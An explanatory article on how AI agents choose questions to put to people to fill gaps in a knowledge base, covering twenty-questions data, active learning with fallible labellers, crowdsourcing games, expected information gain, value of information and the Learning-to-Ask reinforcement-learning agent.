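# How AI agents choose which questions to ask people in order to gain knowledge they lack

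## What the agent is missing and whom it can ask

Many programs, including question-answering systems, recommender systems and conversational assistants, rely on a store of facts, and every such store has gaps. An agent (a program that chooses its own actions) can fill some of its gaps by asking people, who often know what is missing. It cannot fill all of them this way, because people will put up with only a few questions and often do not know the answer either. Researchers in machine learning, crowdsourcing and dialogue systems have studied how an agent should use those few questions.

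In the game of twenty questions, for example, one player thinks of a person and the other tries to identify them with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. *Learning-to-Ask* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2018) uses data from an experimental Chinese version in which a program guesses celebrities and fictional characters. The data form a table with 10,440 rows, one for each person, and 1,819 columns, one for each question. About 96% of the cells are empty. A cell counts as filled only if players have answered that question about that person at least thirty times, because a handful of answers from strangers is weak evidence.

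The program can ask a stranger twenty questions per game, but it can't choose whom the stranger has in mind. Its table has some 18 million empty cells. Even if it used every question to fill one of them, at thirty answers per cell it would need roughly 27 million games. Most of those questions would also be wasted. For example, asking whether someone played power forward is useful if the person is a basketball player, but not if the person is Bill Gates.

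The agent has other ways to get facts. Programs can extract many facts from text, but Chen and colleagues note that the results tend to be imprecise, while experts who enter facts by hand are accurate but expensive. An agent can also predict missing facts from those it already has, which is called passive completion. Asking is attractive when people have the knowledge and will share it cheaply.

### The parts that every method shares

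Methods for choosing questions look very different on the surface, but they all need the same five things:

1. A knowledge base, which is a structured store of facts, with gaps in it.
2. A set of possible questions. In the game above these are the 1,819 columns.
3. A respondent: the person who answers, or a program standing in for that person.
4. A limit on the number of questions, or a price for each one.
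5. An update rule, which fixes how the agent changes its beliefs and its knowledge base after an answer.

The agent scores the possible questions, asks the best one, and applies the update rule. It repeats these steps until it runs out of questions or no longer needs them. Most of the research is about how to score the questions.

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the standard reason for having the agent choose the questions. People know the details of their own case, but they usually don't know which details are relevant or what vocabulary the system uses, so they can't be expected to volunteer the right facts. The textbook also gives an example of how a poor update rule wastes questions. A program tries to work out which light is on by asking about the switches. It learns that switch s2 is up, then two questions later asks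 whether s2 is down. One of its four questions is wasted because the knowledge base has no rule connecting "up" with "down".

### Tables and triples

A knowledge base usually takes one of two forms. In the table form, each row is a thing, each column is a question, and each cell, or entry, records how people answer that question about that thing. The small example below uses invented numbers to show how many of thirty players answered yes, no and "unknown".

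| | Works for Microsoft? | Is fictional? | Played power forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | 26 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 29 / 0 | empty |
| Sherlock Holmes | empty | 27 / 2 / 1 | empty |
| Tim Duncan | empty | 0 / 24 / 6 | 18 / 3 / 9 |

For Gates and Microsoft, Chen and colleagues store a probability distribution over the three answers, about 0.87 for yes and 0.07 each for no and "unknown", rather than a plain "yes". Players make mistakes, and a distribution lets the agent treat the next answer as evidence that may be wrong. It also records that some players don't know the answer. Nine of the thirty players could not say whether Duncan played power forward, so the agent should expect that the next stranger might not know either. For an empty cell, the agent starts with a probability of one third for each answer.

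The other form is a collection of triples, which are facts written as a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Boston, located in, USA). Triples form a network because the tail of one can be the head of another. *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004) describes such a network, with over 1.6 million assertions about everyday life.

Gaps are harder to see in triples than in a table. With 10,000 entities and 100 relations there are ten billion possible triples, nearly all of them false, and a missing triple may be either false or not yet entered. But triples allow more kinds of question. The agent can ask whether Boston is in the USA, or it can leave the tail open and ask where Boston is. Triples and tables also convert into each other fairly easily. For example, fixing the relation and the tail turns "located in the USA" into a yes-or-no column that applies to Boston, Paris and every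 other row.

### Two reasons to ask

Suppose the stranger is thinking of Bill Gates. The agent asks whether the character works for Microsoft, and the stranger says yes.

If the agent does not yet know whom the stranger has in mind, and its table holds answers to this question for many people, then the yes rules most of them out. This is information seeking, because the agent uses knowledge it already has to identify something in the respondent's head. If the agent has already settled on Gates but the Microsoft cell in his row is empty, the same yes gives it a fact it lacked, which is knowledge acquisition. The player notices no difference, and this is much of the game's appeal for Chen and colleagues, because people contribute facts while they think they are only playing.

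The distinction also applies outside games. A diagnostic program that asks a patient about symptoms is seeking information, since it already has the medical knowledge and needs facts about this patient. If it asks a specialist which symptoms go with a rare disease, it is acquiring knowledge.

Identifying the person and acquiring new facts require different questions. To identify the person, the agent needs a column where it already knows the remaining candidates' answers and those answers differ. An empty column doesn't help with that, because no answer would favour one candidate over another, but asking about it is how the agent acquires new facts.

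Identifying the person and acquiring new facts also compete for the same twenty questions, but acquisition depends on identification because the agent has to store each fact under the right name. If the agent guesses Steve Jobs when the stranger meant Bill Gates, it stores a truthful answer about Gates as a false entry about Jobs. Chen and colleagues therefore built a system that spends the first part of each game on identification and the rest on new facts. In principle, an early answer could serve both purposes. Once the agent knows that the person is Gates, it can also store each answer that led it there as a fact about Gates, which at least adds a vote to a cell that already had some.

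### Active learning and its ideal labeller

Much of the theory about choosing what to ask comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program picks the examples that a person then labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the usual cycle. The program trains on a few labelled examples, searches a large pool of unlabelled ones for those it is least sure how to label, asks a person to label them, and trains again. In one of the survey's examples, the task is to sort 2,000 online posts into those about baseball and those about hockey. After 30 labels, a program that had asked about the posts it was least sure of classified 81% correctly, against 73% for one that had asked about posts at random. Theorists call the source of the labels an "oracle", and the classical setting assumes that it always answers and is always right.

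*Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) lists the assumptions in this idealisation: the oracle is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and charges the same for every question. People break all of these assumptions. They make mistakes, disagree with one another, and need more effort for hard questions than easy ones. For an agent with gaps in its knowledge, the most awkward failure is probably a person not knowing the answer. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim, 1994) considers a teacher who does not know how to classify an example, so repeating the question doesn't help, though it can average out careless mistakes.

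Sometimes a question lacks answerability, meaning that the people asked cannot realistically supply what the agent requests, even if they have the relevant skill. Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum in which a program learning to read handwriting generated its own images for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters that contained no recognisable character, so the labellers could not identify them.

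Disagreement between labellers is a subtler problem, because some of it is informative. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) separates differences caused by error from those that reflect real variation in how people see the example. The assumption of an ideal labeller has outlasted early theory. The paper finds that work on active learning still often relies on simplifying assumptions about labels that rarely hold once this variation is taken into account.

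Supplying facts also differs from labelling posts about sport in that people are more likely not to know the answer. A labeller can read the post on the screen, while a respondent in twenty questions has to rely on memory. Errors also have a more direct effect in knowledge acquisition, because the agent stores the answer itself in its knowledge base. In active learning, the agent uses the labels to learn a general rule for labelling other posts.

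### Collecting facts from volunteers and players

AI researchers asked people for facts long before agents chose the questions. Much of this work concerned common sense, knowledge that everyone has and few people bother to write down, such as that chairs are for sitting on and that people with colds sneeze. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, had a small team of knowledge engineers encode this knowledge in a formal language called CycL. The engineers both decided what the system needed to know and supplied it.

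Open Mind Common Sense, a website from the MIT Media Lab, gave the same task to the public. In *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, Singh (2002) reports about 400,000 pieces of knowledge from some 8,000 people, who needed no training because they wrote in plain English. The designers chose the prompts, devising about 25 activities. Some were templates with a blank to fill ("A hammer is for ____"), and others were much looser. One of these showed a two-sentence story in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor, and contributors replied with whatever background knowledge came to mind, such as that the doctor wore a stethoscope.

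Singh kept the free-form activities because he worried that templates alone would capture only a small part of what people could express. The worry seems justified, since about a third of the collected material fitted none of the team's patterns. By 2004 the project had collected 700,000 sentences from over 14,000 people, and Liu and Singh automatically generated ConceptNet's triples from those sentences.

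The supply of volunteers is limited, but games with a purpose reached more people, who produced useful data as a by-product of having fun. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the best known of these, the ESP game, which went online in August 2003. Two strangers who cannot communicate see the same image, and each types words until both have typed the same one, which becomes a label for the image. In four months, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images.

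The designers drew the images at random from the web, with light filtering, rather than choosing them for what a label would teach. Two features of the game did steer players towards missing labels, though. Once a pair had agreed on a word, it became taboo for later pairs, who had to find another. In an early example of a system using a refusal to answer as information, the game also withdrew an image when pair after pair passed on it, on the assumption that players had no more labels to give or found the picture too complex.

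However, the number of labels overstates how much knowledge the game collected. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argued that players who need to match a stranger will type the obvious word, and that a program can often predict it from the labels already there. They wrote a program that played without looking at the image. It agreed with its human partner on a label for 69% of images, and for 81% of those that had at least one taboo word. The second figure is more damaging because taboo words were supposed to draw out something new, but they also gave the program a hint about the picture.

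Verbosity, another of von Ahn's games, collected common-sense facts directly. The game gives one player a word, and that player chooses facts to list about it until the other player guesses the word. In August 2009 the Open Mind team announced on its blog, ConceptNet (2009), that it had imported nearly 200,000 statements from Verbosity. The data was noisy and needed filtering, but it included useful "is not" statements about how one thing differs from another. Open Mind had never collected these because it had no prompts for them.

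In the same year the Open Mind group let a program choose the questions. *An interface for targeted collection of common sense knowledge* (Speer, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of twenty questions in which the user thinks of a concept, such as a microwave oven, and the program asks about it. The program draws its questions from the Open Mind knowledge base, using statistical classification to find the most informative characteristics. Each characteristic pairs a relation with a concept, so the program in effect turns triples into the columns of a table. According to the team's blog, the questions are meant to help AnalogySpace, the group's inference program, infer further facts about the new concept. People would then have to answer fewer questions.

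According to a reader's 2010 summary of *An interface for targeted collection of common sense knowledge*, users enjoyed the game more than the existing Open Mind interface, were more willing to use it again, and took considerably less time. The comparison measured users' experience and speed of entry, and a fast, pleasant interface could still collect facts of little value. Nine years later, Chen and colleagues described the work as mainly interface design that relied on classification methods and hand-tuned rules to produce its questions. They wanted the agent to learn for itself which questions to ask.

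## Scoring a question by the information its answer is expected to bring

An agent that chooses its own questions needs a score to compare them. A common choice is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It measures how much an answer will reduce the agent's uncertainty about some target, on average. In a game of twenty questions, for example, the target is the person the other player has in mind.

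### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, their entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The quantity $-\log_2 p_i$ measures how surprising outcome $i$ would be. It is 0 for a certain outcome, 1 for an outcome with probability one half and 2 for an outcome with probability one quarter. Entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely people has an entropy of 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions that each halve the field will identify the person. Entropy is lower when one outcome dominates. For example, 26 "yes" answers, 2 "no" answers and 2 "unknown" answers about Bill Gates and Microsoft give about 0.7 bits, because the answer is usually "yes".

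### Expected information gain

Call the target $T$ and the answer $Y$. The expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy of the target minus its average entropy after the answer:

$$\text{EIG} = H(T) - \sum_y P(y)\, H(T \mid y)$$

$H(T)$ is the agent's current uncertainty about the target, and $H(T \mid y)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the respondent answered $y$. The agent doesn't know which answer it will get, so it averages the remaining uncertainty over all possible answers, weighting each by its probability $P(y)$.

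Swapping the target and the answer gives the same number:

$$\text{EIG} = H(Y) - \sum_t P(t)\, H(Y \mid t)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is how hard the answer is to predict now, and $H(Y \mid t)$ is how hard it would still be to predict if the agent knew the target was $t$. The agent subtracts this remaining unpredictability because it comes from respondents who make mistakes or don't know the answer. The two formulas agree because both equal $H(T) + H(Y) - H(T,Y)$, where $H(T,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. The answer-based formula is often easier to compute, since a question may have three possible answers while the target may be any of 10,000 people.

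Suppose eight people are equally likely to be the target. The answer to question A is "yes" for four of them, and every respondent knows the answer. The answer to question B is also "yes" for four of them, but half of all respondents say "unknown", whoever the target is.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes / no / "unknown" | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
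| Its average entropy once the agent knows the target | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

For B, knowing the target tells the agent whether the true answer is yes or no, but not whether the respondent will know it. That is as unpredictable as a coin toss, hence the 1 bit. The target-based formula gives the same result. Half the time the respondent says yes or no, which leaves four candidates and 2 bits. The other half of the time all eight candidates and 3 bits remain. The average is 2.5 bits, which is 0.5 less than the agent started with. (If people knew the answer more often for some targets than for others, "unknown" would itself be evidence.)

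An agent that asks the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict would choose B. This rule is called uncertainty sampling, and the program that sorted baseball posts from hockey posts followed it. It works well with an ideal labeller, because $H(Y \mid t)$ is then zero for every question and the gain equals the entropy of the answer. With ordinary people, an agent following this rule tends to ask questions they can't answer.

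Wrong answers do more harm than missing ones. Suppose that everyone answers question A, but 11% of them get it wrong. The entropy of the answer is still 1 bit, but half a bit of that would remain even if the agent knew the target. The gain therefore drops to 0.5 bits, the same as if half of the respondents didn't know the answer. Errors do more harm because the agent can recognise and ignore an "unknown", but can't tell which answers are wrong.

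*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, with illustrative numbers, in which an agent is trying to identify a man born in the twentieth century. If it asks whether he is European, the answer has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the expected information gain is 0.80 bits. If it asks whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal, the answer has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but the expected gain is only 0.01 bits because the agent would be almost as unsure of the answer even if it knew who he was.

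They also tested how much the subtraction matters, using language models to estimate these quantities and simulate respondents. Six models played twenty questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. In all eighteen combinations of model and category, choosing questions by expected information gain won more games than choosing them by answer entropy. The difference was 5 to 12 percentage points for animals and 9 to 25 for celebrities. In a separate task, learning people's taste in films, choosing by answer entropy did no better than telling the model to ask informative questions.

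### What more answers can settle

An agent acquiring knowledge is trying to determine the content of an entry. Its uncertainty may be about what a particular respondent will say, what share of people would say yes, or what is true.

Suppose thirty players have said whether a certain politician was a good leader, and they split evenly. The agent can't predict the next answer, so the answer's entropy is 1 bit. It will be no better at predicting the thousandth answer, because people disagree. More answers only reduce its uncertainty about the share of players who say yes. If the agent starts out treating every share as equally likely, the first answer brings 0.28 bits about the share, and the thirty-first brings about 0.02. An agent that used uncertainty sampling wouldn't account for this decline and might keep asking about the politician indefinitely.

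The error of an estimated share falls with the square root of the number of answers. To see why, count each yes as 1 and every other answer as 0. If the true share is $p$, each count has variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent answers add up, so the total of $n$ answers has variance $np(1-p)$ and a typical error of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The estimated share is this total divided by $n$, so its typical error is

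$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 18 of 30 players say that Tim Duncan played power forward, the estimate is 60% with a typical error of 9 percentage points. Halving that error takes a total of 120 answers, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,400. The win rates that Choudhury and colleagues report each come from 100 games, so by the same calculation they have a typical error of up to 5 points. Their consistency across eighteen comparisons is therefore better evidence than any single comparison.

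Whether Duncan really played power forward is another matter. More answers tell the agent what people say, which leads to the truth only if people are right more often than wrong. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, makes that assumption and uses it to limit the risk of error. If each answer is wrong with probability $\alpha$, the majority of $R$ independent answers is wrong with probability at most

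$$2e^{-2R(1/2-\alpha)^2}$$

When 10% of answers are wrong, thirty answers lower this limit to about 1 in 7,000. When 40% are wrong, thirty answers guarantee nothing, and the agent needs 185 to lower the limit to 5%. The agent also has to ask different people, since someone who is mistaken about Duncan will probably repeat the mistake.

### One question at a time or several ahead

The simplest way to use expected information gain is to choose questions greedily. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain, updates its beliefs, and scores all the questions again. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) finds that this works well on many real datasets.

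However, a greedy agent can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose it wants to know whether Ann and Ben live in the same city, and each is equally likely to live in Boston or Paris. Asking where Ann lives has zero gain, because Ben is still equally likely to live in her city or the other one. Asking only where Ben lives has zero gain for the same reason, but the two answers together reveal whether they live in the same city, which is one bit of information. A greedy agent would choose a question with any gain over either of these, while an agent planning two questions ahead would find the pair.

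The computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly with the number of questions. With the 1,819 questions in the celebrity game and three possible answers to each, there are about 10 million combinations of a question, an answer and a second question. Planning three questions ahead raises this to about 54 billion. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) shows that an agent can sometimes plan the whole sequence step by step, but the method assumes measurements without noise, and human answers are rarely free of it.

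Sometimes the agent has to choose several questions before it hears any answers. *Human-Assisted Graph Search* (Parameswaran, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2011) deals with paid workers on crowdsourcing sites, who may take a long time to pick up a question, so posting a batch is more practical. In one example, the agent has to find the right category for a picture in a tree of vehicles. It asks three questions at once: is this a car, is it a Nissan, and is it a Mercedes? If the answers are yes, yes and no, the agent still has to choose between "Nissan" and the two Nissan models in the tree. For trees like this one, the paper gives a fast method for choosing the batch that leaves the fewest candidates in the worst case. For general networks of categories, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best batch.

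Asking questions in batches saves time but takes more questions. Suppose eight people have different birth dates and the agent can ask only whether the target was born before a given date. It needs three questions if it asks them one at a time. In a single batch, it needs all seven dividing dates to be sure of the answer. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021) shows that, in the worst case, an agent with $s$ candidates and $r$ successive batches needs roughly $s^{1/r}$ times as many questions as it would asking one at a time, ignoring smaller terms. For 10,440 people, that factor is 10,440 with one batch, about 100 with two and about 22 with three.

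### What the guarantees for greedy questioning promise

The best-studied greedy rule is generalised binary search, in which the agent asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. If the candidates are equally likely and every answer is a correct yes or no, this question also has the highest expected information gain.

Each yes-or-no question can at best split the remaining candidates in half, so no method can guarantee to identify one of $N$ candidates in fewer than $\log_2 N$ questions. For 10,440 people, that means at least 14 questions. But questions that split the candidates evenly may not exist. If the agent can ask about only one person at a time, such as "Is it Bill Gates?", each "no" rules out one person, and it may need more than 10,000 questions.

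Nowak therefore places two conditions on the available questions. First, some mix of them must get roughly as many yeses as noes from every candidate. Second, it must be possible to get from any question to any other in small steps, each of which changes the answer for only a few candidates. Under these conditions, the number of questions needed stays within a constant multiple of $\log N$. In the most favourable case, his formula gives a limit of 23 questions for 10,440 people.

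Without such conditions, the guarantees are much looser. Szyfelbein (2026) explains in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* that finding the plan with the fewest questions is NP-hard. Efficient methods can come within a factor proportional to $\log n$ of the best plan for $n$ candidates, and for most versions of the problem, provably no efficient method can do fundamentally better unless P = NP. His method greedily chooses a group of questions, because sometimes no single question rules out many candidates. It always needs less than $3.65 \log_2 n$ times as many questions as the best plan. For 10,440 people that is a factor of about 49, so if the best plan took 14 questions, the guarantee would allow nearly 700. The guarantee excludes only the very worst plans, so it is of little use to a player limited to twenty questions.

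Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a general property that makes greedy choice safe. Let $f$ measure what the answers so far have achieved, such as the total probability of the candidates they rule out. Let $\Delta(q \mid \psi)$ be the expected increase in $f$ from asking question $q$ after the answers $\psi$. Then $f$ is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) \geq \Delta(q \mid \psi')$$

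whenever $\psi'$ contains all the answers in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, asking other questions first never makes a question more useful. The questions about Ann and Ben break this condition, because asking about Ann makes the question about Ben useful.

If $f$ has this property and no question is expected to reduce the value of $f$, a greedy agent achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best plan achieves with the same number of questions. With twice as many questions as that plan, the agent achieves at least 86% of what the plan does. This guarantee is reassuring when each answer has value of its own. It is much less informative when the goal is to identify a person, since two even splits already rule out 75% of the candidates.

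For identification, a better measure is the number of questions the agent needs to finish. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, recount that Golovin and Krause claimed in 2011 that greedy choice needs at most $1 + \ln Q$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $Q$ is the value of $f$ at which the agent is done. Other researchers found a flaw in the proof in 2017, and a corrected version gave the weaker limit $(1 + \ln Q)^2$. Harris and Nagarajan then disproved this limit too, with a small counterexample.

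In the counterexample, the agent wants to see one positive test result. Test a checks hidden events 1 and 2, test b checks 3 and 4, and test c checks 1 and 3. A more expensive test, d, is always positive. Tests a, b and c look equally good at first. If the agent starts with c and gets a negative result, it needs both a and b to check the remaining events, whereas a and b alone would have covered all four. Since $Q = 1$ here, both earlier limits imply that greedy choice is optimal, yet it costs 15% more than the best plan. In a larger example it costs 30% more. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) proves a limit of $4(1 + \ln Q)$, so greedy choice still costs at most a logarithmic factor more than the best plan, but with a larger constant than the earlier limits gave.

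These results assume that the agent knows the correct prior probabilities and that answers to earlier questions don't increase the expected gain from later ones. For generalised binary search, Golovin and Krause also assume that every answer is correct. Modest errors in the probabilities have a limited effect. If they lead the agent to ask questions with only half the best available gain, the 63% guarantee falls to 39%.

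Choosing questions is harder when answers are unreliable. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, treat each combination of a candidate and a pattern of mistakes as a separate hypothesis. The agent needs to know which candidate is right, but not which mistakes people made. Generalised binary search ignores this difference and picks the test that rules out the most probability on average. In the paper's simplest example, which involves no noise, there are $n$ equally likely hypotheses, the agent can test any of them directly, and it only needs to know whether the last one is true. One test of the last would be enough. However, every test rules out the same amount of probability on average, so the agent may test the others first and need about $n/2$ tests. Measuring information gain only about what the agent needs to know fixes this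 example, but the paper gives others in which that rule also needs vastly more tests than the best plan.

Their alternative scores a question by how many pairs of hypotheses it would separate, counting only pairs that would lead to different conclusions and weighting them by probability. This score does have diminishing returns, although the cost limit they derived from it relied on the theorem whose proof later turned out to be flawed. They tested a fast approximation by using it to work out which economic theory best describes how a person makes risky choices, and it usually did better than information gain, uncertainty sampling and generalised binary search.

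Greedy questioning can still work well when mistakes are independent. Nowak has the agent multiply the weight of each candidate that fits the answer by $1 - \beta$ and the weight of every other candidate by $\beta$, with $\beta < 1/2$, so one wrong answer lowers the right candidate's weight without eliminating it. Under his conditions on the questions, the number needed still grows in proportion to $\log N$. Greedy choice is optimal for finding a number by asking whether it is above or below some value. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) cites a proof that asking about the median of the agent's current beliefs minimises the remaining entropy, even when a fixed proportion of answers are wrong.

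### When an answer is worth having

Expected information gain weights every bit of information about the target equally, but an agent making a decision may need only some of that information. The value of information instead measures how much the answer is expected to improve the decision, minus a penalty for asking.

Let $U(t,a)$ be how good action $a$ is if the target is $t$, and let $b(t)$ be the probability the agent gives to $t$. If it acts now, it chooses the action with the highest expected result, which is worth

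$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_t b(t)\, U(t,a)$$

After an answer $y$, its beliefs change to $b_y$ and the best action is worth $V(b_y)$. With a cost $c$ per question, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, score a question $q$ as

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely strains of an infection, and the same drug cures both. Asking which strain it is gives the agent one bit of information, but the agent will recommend the drug either way. The answer is therefore worth nothing to the decision, and after subtracting the cost of asking, $c$, the value of information is $-c$.

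A question with a much smaller information gain can be worth far more. Suppose the patient has a 5% chance of being allergic to the drug. The drug is worth 10 points to a patient without the allergy and −100 to one with it, while a weaker alternative is worth 8 to anyone. Without asking, the agent should choose the alternative, because the drug averages 4.5. If it asks and the patient knows the answer, it can give the drug to the 95% who tolerate it and the alternative to the rest, for an average of 9.9. The question brings 0.29 bits and improves the decision by 1.9 points.

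Acting now is worth $V(b)$, while asking question $q$ and then acting is worth $\sum_y P(y \mid q) V(b_y) - c$. The agent should therefore ask a question only if its value of information, the second quantity minus the first, is positive, and stop when no available question has a positive value. If $c$ were zero, the value of information would never be negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

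But the rule accounts for only the next question, so it can make the agent stop too soon. In the earlier example of eight equally likely people, suppose the agent gets a prize of 1 for naming the right person and a penalty of 0.2 for each question. Guessing now is worth 1/8, or 0.125. Asking question A first raises the chance of success to 1/4, but the penalty reduces the value to 0.05, so by this rule the agent should guess at once. Yet three questions that each halve the field would guarantee the prize, for a total of 0.4. Each question brings 1 bit, but the three raise the chance of winning by 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. Because each question adds more than the last, the agent has to compare guessing now with asking a whole series of questions.

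An agent can also safely stop asking, even if it plans several questions ahead, once $(1-p)U$ is no more than the penalty for asking one question. Here $p$ is the probability that its best guess is right, and $U$ is the reward for being right. Even perfect information can add no more than $(1-p)U$, so no plan to ask questions is worth starting. *LAVOIR* (2026) makes the related point that the value of any question approaches zero as a model becomes certain, provided that its probabilities are accurate. A program trained to predict the value of questions did not learn this by itself for unfamiliar kinds of input.

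Experiments with language models suggest that the one-step rule is useful even though it looks only one step ahead. Dong and colleagues compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with stopping at a chosen level of confidence. Their tasks included guessing animals, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and diagnosing diseases, where it earned 10. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed confidence level has to be retuned whenever the stakes or costs change, whereas the value of information accounts for both.

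*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results with fewer questions than choosing questions by information gain. Its agent takes into account that people may correct it after it acts. When corrections are easy, acting first often works better, because a correction gives the agent the same information as an answer.

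The value of information is harder to apply to knowledge acquisition. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) can measure the value of a missing fact by regret, roughly the loss from deciding without it, because each of its tasks has a definite decision. An agent filling gaps in a general knowledge base usually doesn't know which decisions the facts will be used for. But it can estimate how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty about an entry, so expected information gain is often the more practical score.

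## A twenty-questions agent that collects new facts while it plays

Learning-to-Ask, an agent built by Chen and colleagues in 2018, learns from practice games which questions help to identify the player's character, rather than calculating expected information gain. It uses a separate score to choose which missing facts to ask about. In the test of the whole system, the agent asks 17 questions to identify the character and settles on a guess. Before revealing the guess, it uses its last three questions to collect missing facts about that character.

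Most of the experiments use a smaller version of the celebrity table, with the 500 most popular characters and the 500 questions asked most often about them. About 58% of its entries are empty. As in the full table, an empty entry assigns each of the three answers a probability of one third.

### Learning to identify the character

The agent learns by trial and error guided by a reward, a method called reinforcement learning. It gets +1 if its guess is right, −1 if it is wrong, and nothing for individual questions. This makes it hard to work out which questions helped it win.

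Q-learning, the method used here, estimates a quantity $Q(s,a)$. This is the reward the agent can expect if it asks question $a$ when the game is in state $s$, and from then on always asks the question with the highest estimate. After each answer, a neural network adjusts its estimates to reduce

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new state of the game, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the network estimates the value of asking whether the character is an athlete at 0.2. The player says yes, and the network now estimates the value of the best next question at 0.6. No reward arrives in the middle of a game, so the target is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, and training raises the estimate of 0.2 towards it. For the last question, the target is the final reward of +1 or −1. Over many games, wins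 and losses therefore change the estimates for earlier and earlier questions.

The network also needs a description of the game so far. The simplest is a list of 2,000 numbers, four for each question, that record whether the agent has asked it and what the answer was. Nearly all of these numbers are zero. Chen and colleagues got better results from a recurrent network, which processes the questions and answers one at a time and keeps a running summary of 32 numbers. It also learns a short numerical description of each question. After training, "Is the character a football player?" and a question about wearing the number 10 shirt had similar descriptions, without anyone labeling them as related.

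The network has no access to the table of characters, so it has to learn from wins and losses which questions are useful. In one experiment, the agents trained for 25 million steps, or 1.25 million games of twenty questions. Because training takes so many games, the agent practised against a simulated respondent, a program that picks a character according to popularity and draws each answer at random from the matching entry in the table.

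The agent does use the table for its guess. If $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the player's answers, the probability of character $g$ is

$$P(g \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) \propto P_0(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid g)$$

where $P_0(g)$ is the character's probability before the game, ideally based on popularity. This is called naive Bayes. Suppose Bill Gates and Steve Jobs are equally likely, and a player who is thinking of Gates says by mistake that the character does not work for Microsoft. If 7% of players say "no" about Gates and 93% say it about Jobs, the odds become 13 to 1 in favour of Jobs. Two further answers that are each nine times as likely for Gates turn this into 6 to 1 in favour of Gates. "Unknown" counts as evidence in the same way, if players say it more often about one candidate than about another.

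The method is "naive" because it assumes that, for a given character, each answer is independent of the others. The simulated player satisfies this assumption by design, but a real player who confuses two footballers may give several wrong answers that all point to the same wrong person. Naive Bayes would count each of those answers as separate evidence.

### How often the agent wins

Chen and colleagues measured win rates over 10,000 simulated games, so the sampling error is only about half a percentage point. In these games, the agents used all twenty questions to try to identify the answer.

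| Method | 500 characters | 10,440 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 85% | 62% |
| Network that reads the full list | 72% | not tested |
| Entropy heuristic | 52% | 29% |
| Simple linear learner | 40% | not tested |

The larger table is harder partly because it has more characters and partly because 96% of its entries are empty. When the agent asks about an empty entry, the simulated player picks one of the three answers at random.

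The entropy heuristic was the best of several the team designed by hand. It turns each entry into an average, counting yes as 1, no as −1 and "unknown" as 0. It asks the question whose averages have the highest entropy across the remaining candidates. After each answer, it adds the difference between the answer and each candidate's average to a running total for that candidate. It drops candidates whose total reaches 15 and finally guesses the one with the lowest total. Since one answer adds at most 2, the heuristic can't drop anyone before the eighth answer.

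This is a weak form of information gain, because "unknown" isn't halfway between yes and no. Suppose 15 players answered yes and 15 answered no to a question about Napoleon, while 20 answered yes and 10 answered "unknown" to the same question about Tim Duncan. The averages are 0 and 0.67. If the current player says "unknown", the heuristic adds nothing to Napoleon's total and 0.67 to Duncan's. It treats the answer as evidence for Napoleon, although nobody has ever said "unknown" about him and a third of players have said it about Duncan. Empty entries also average 0, so the heuristic can't distinguish a question that divides people from one nobody has answered.

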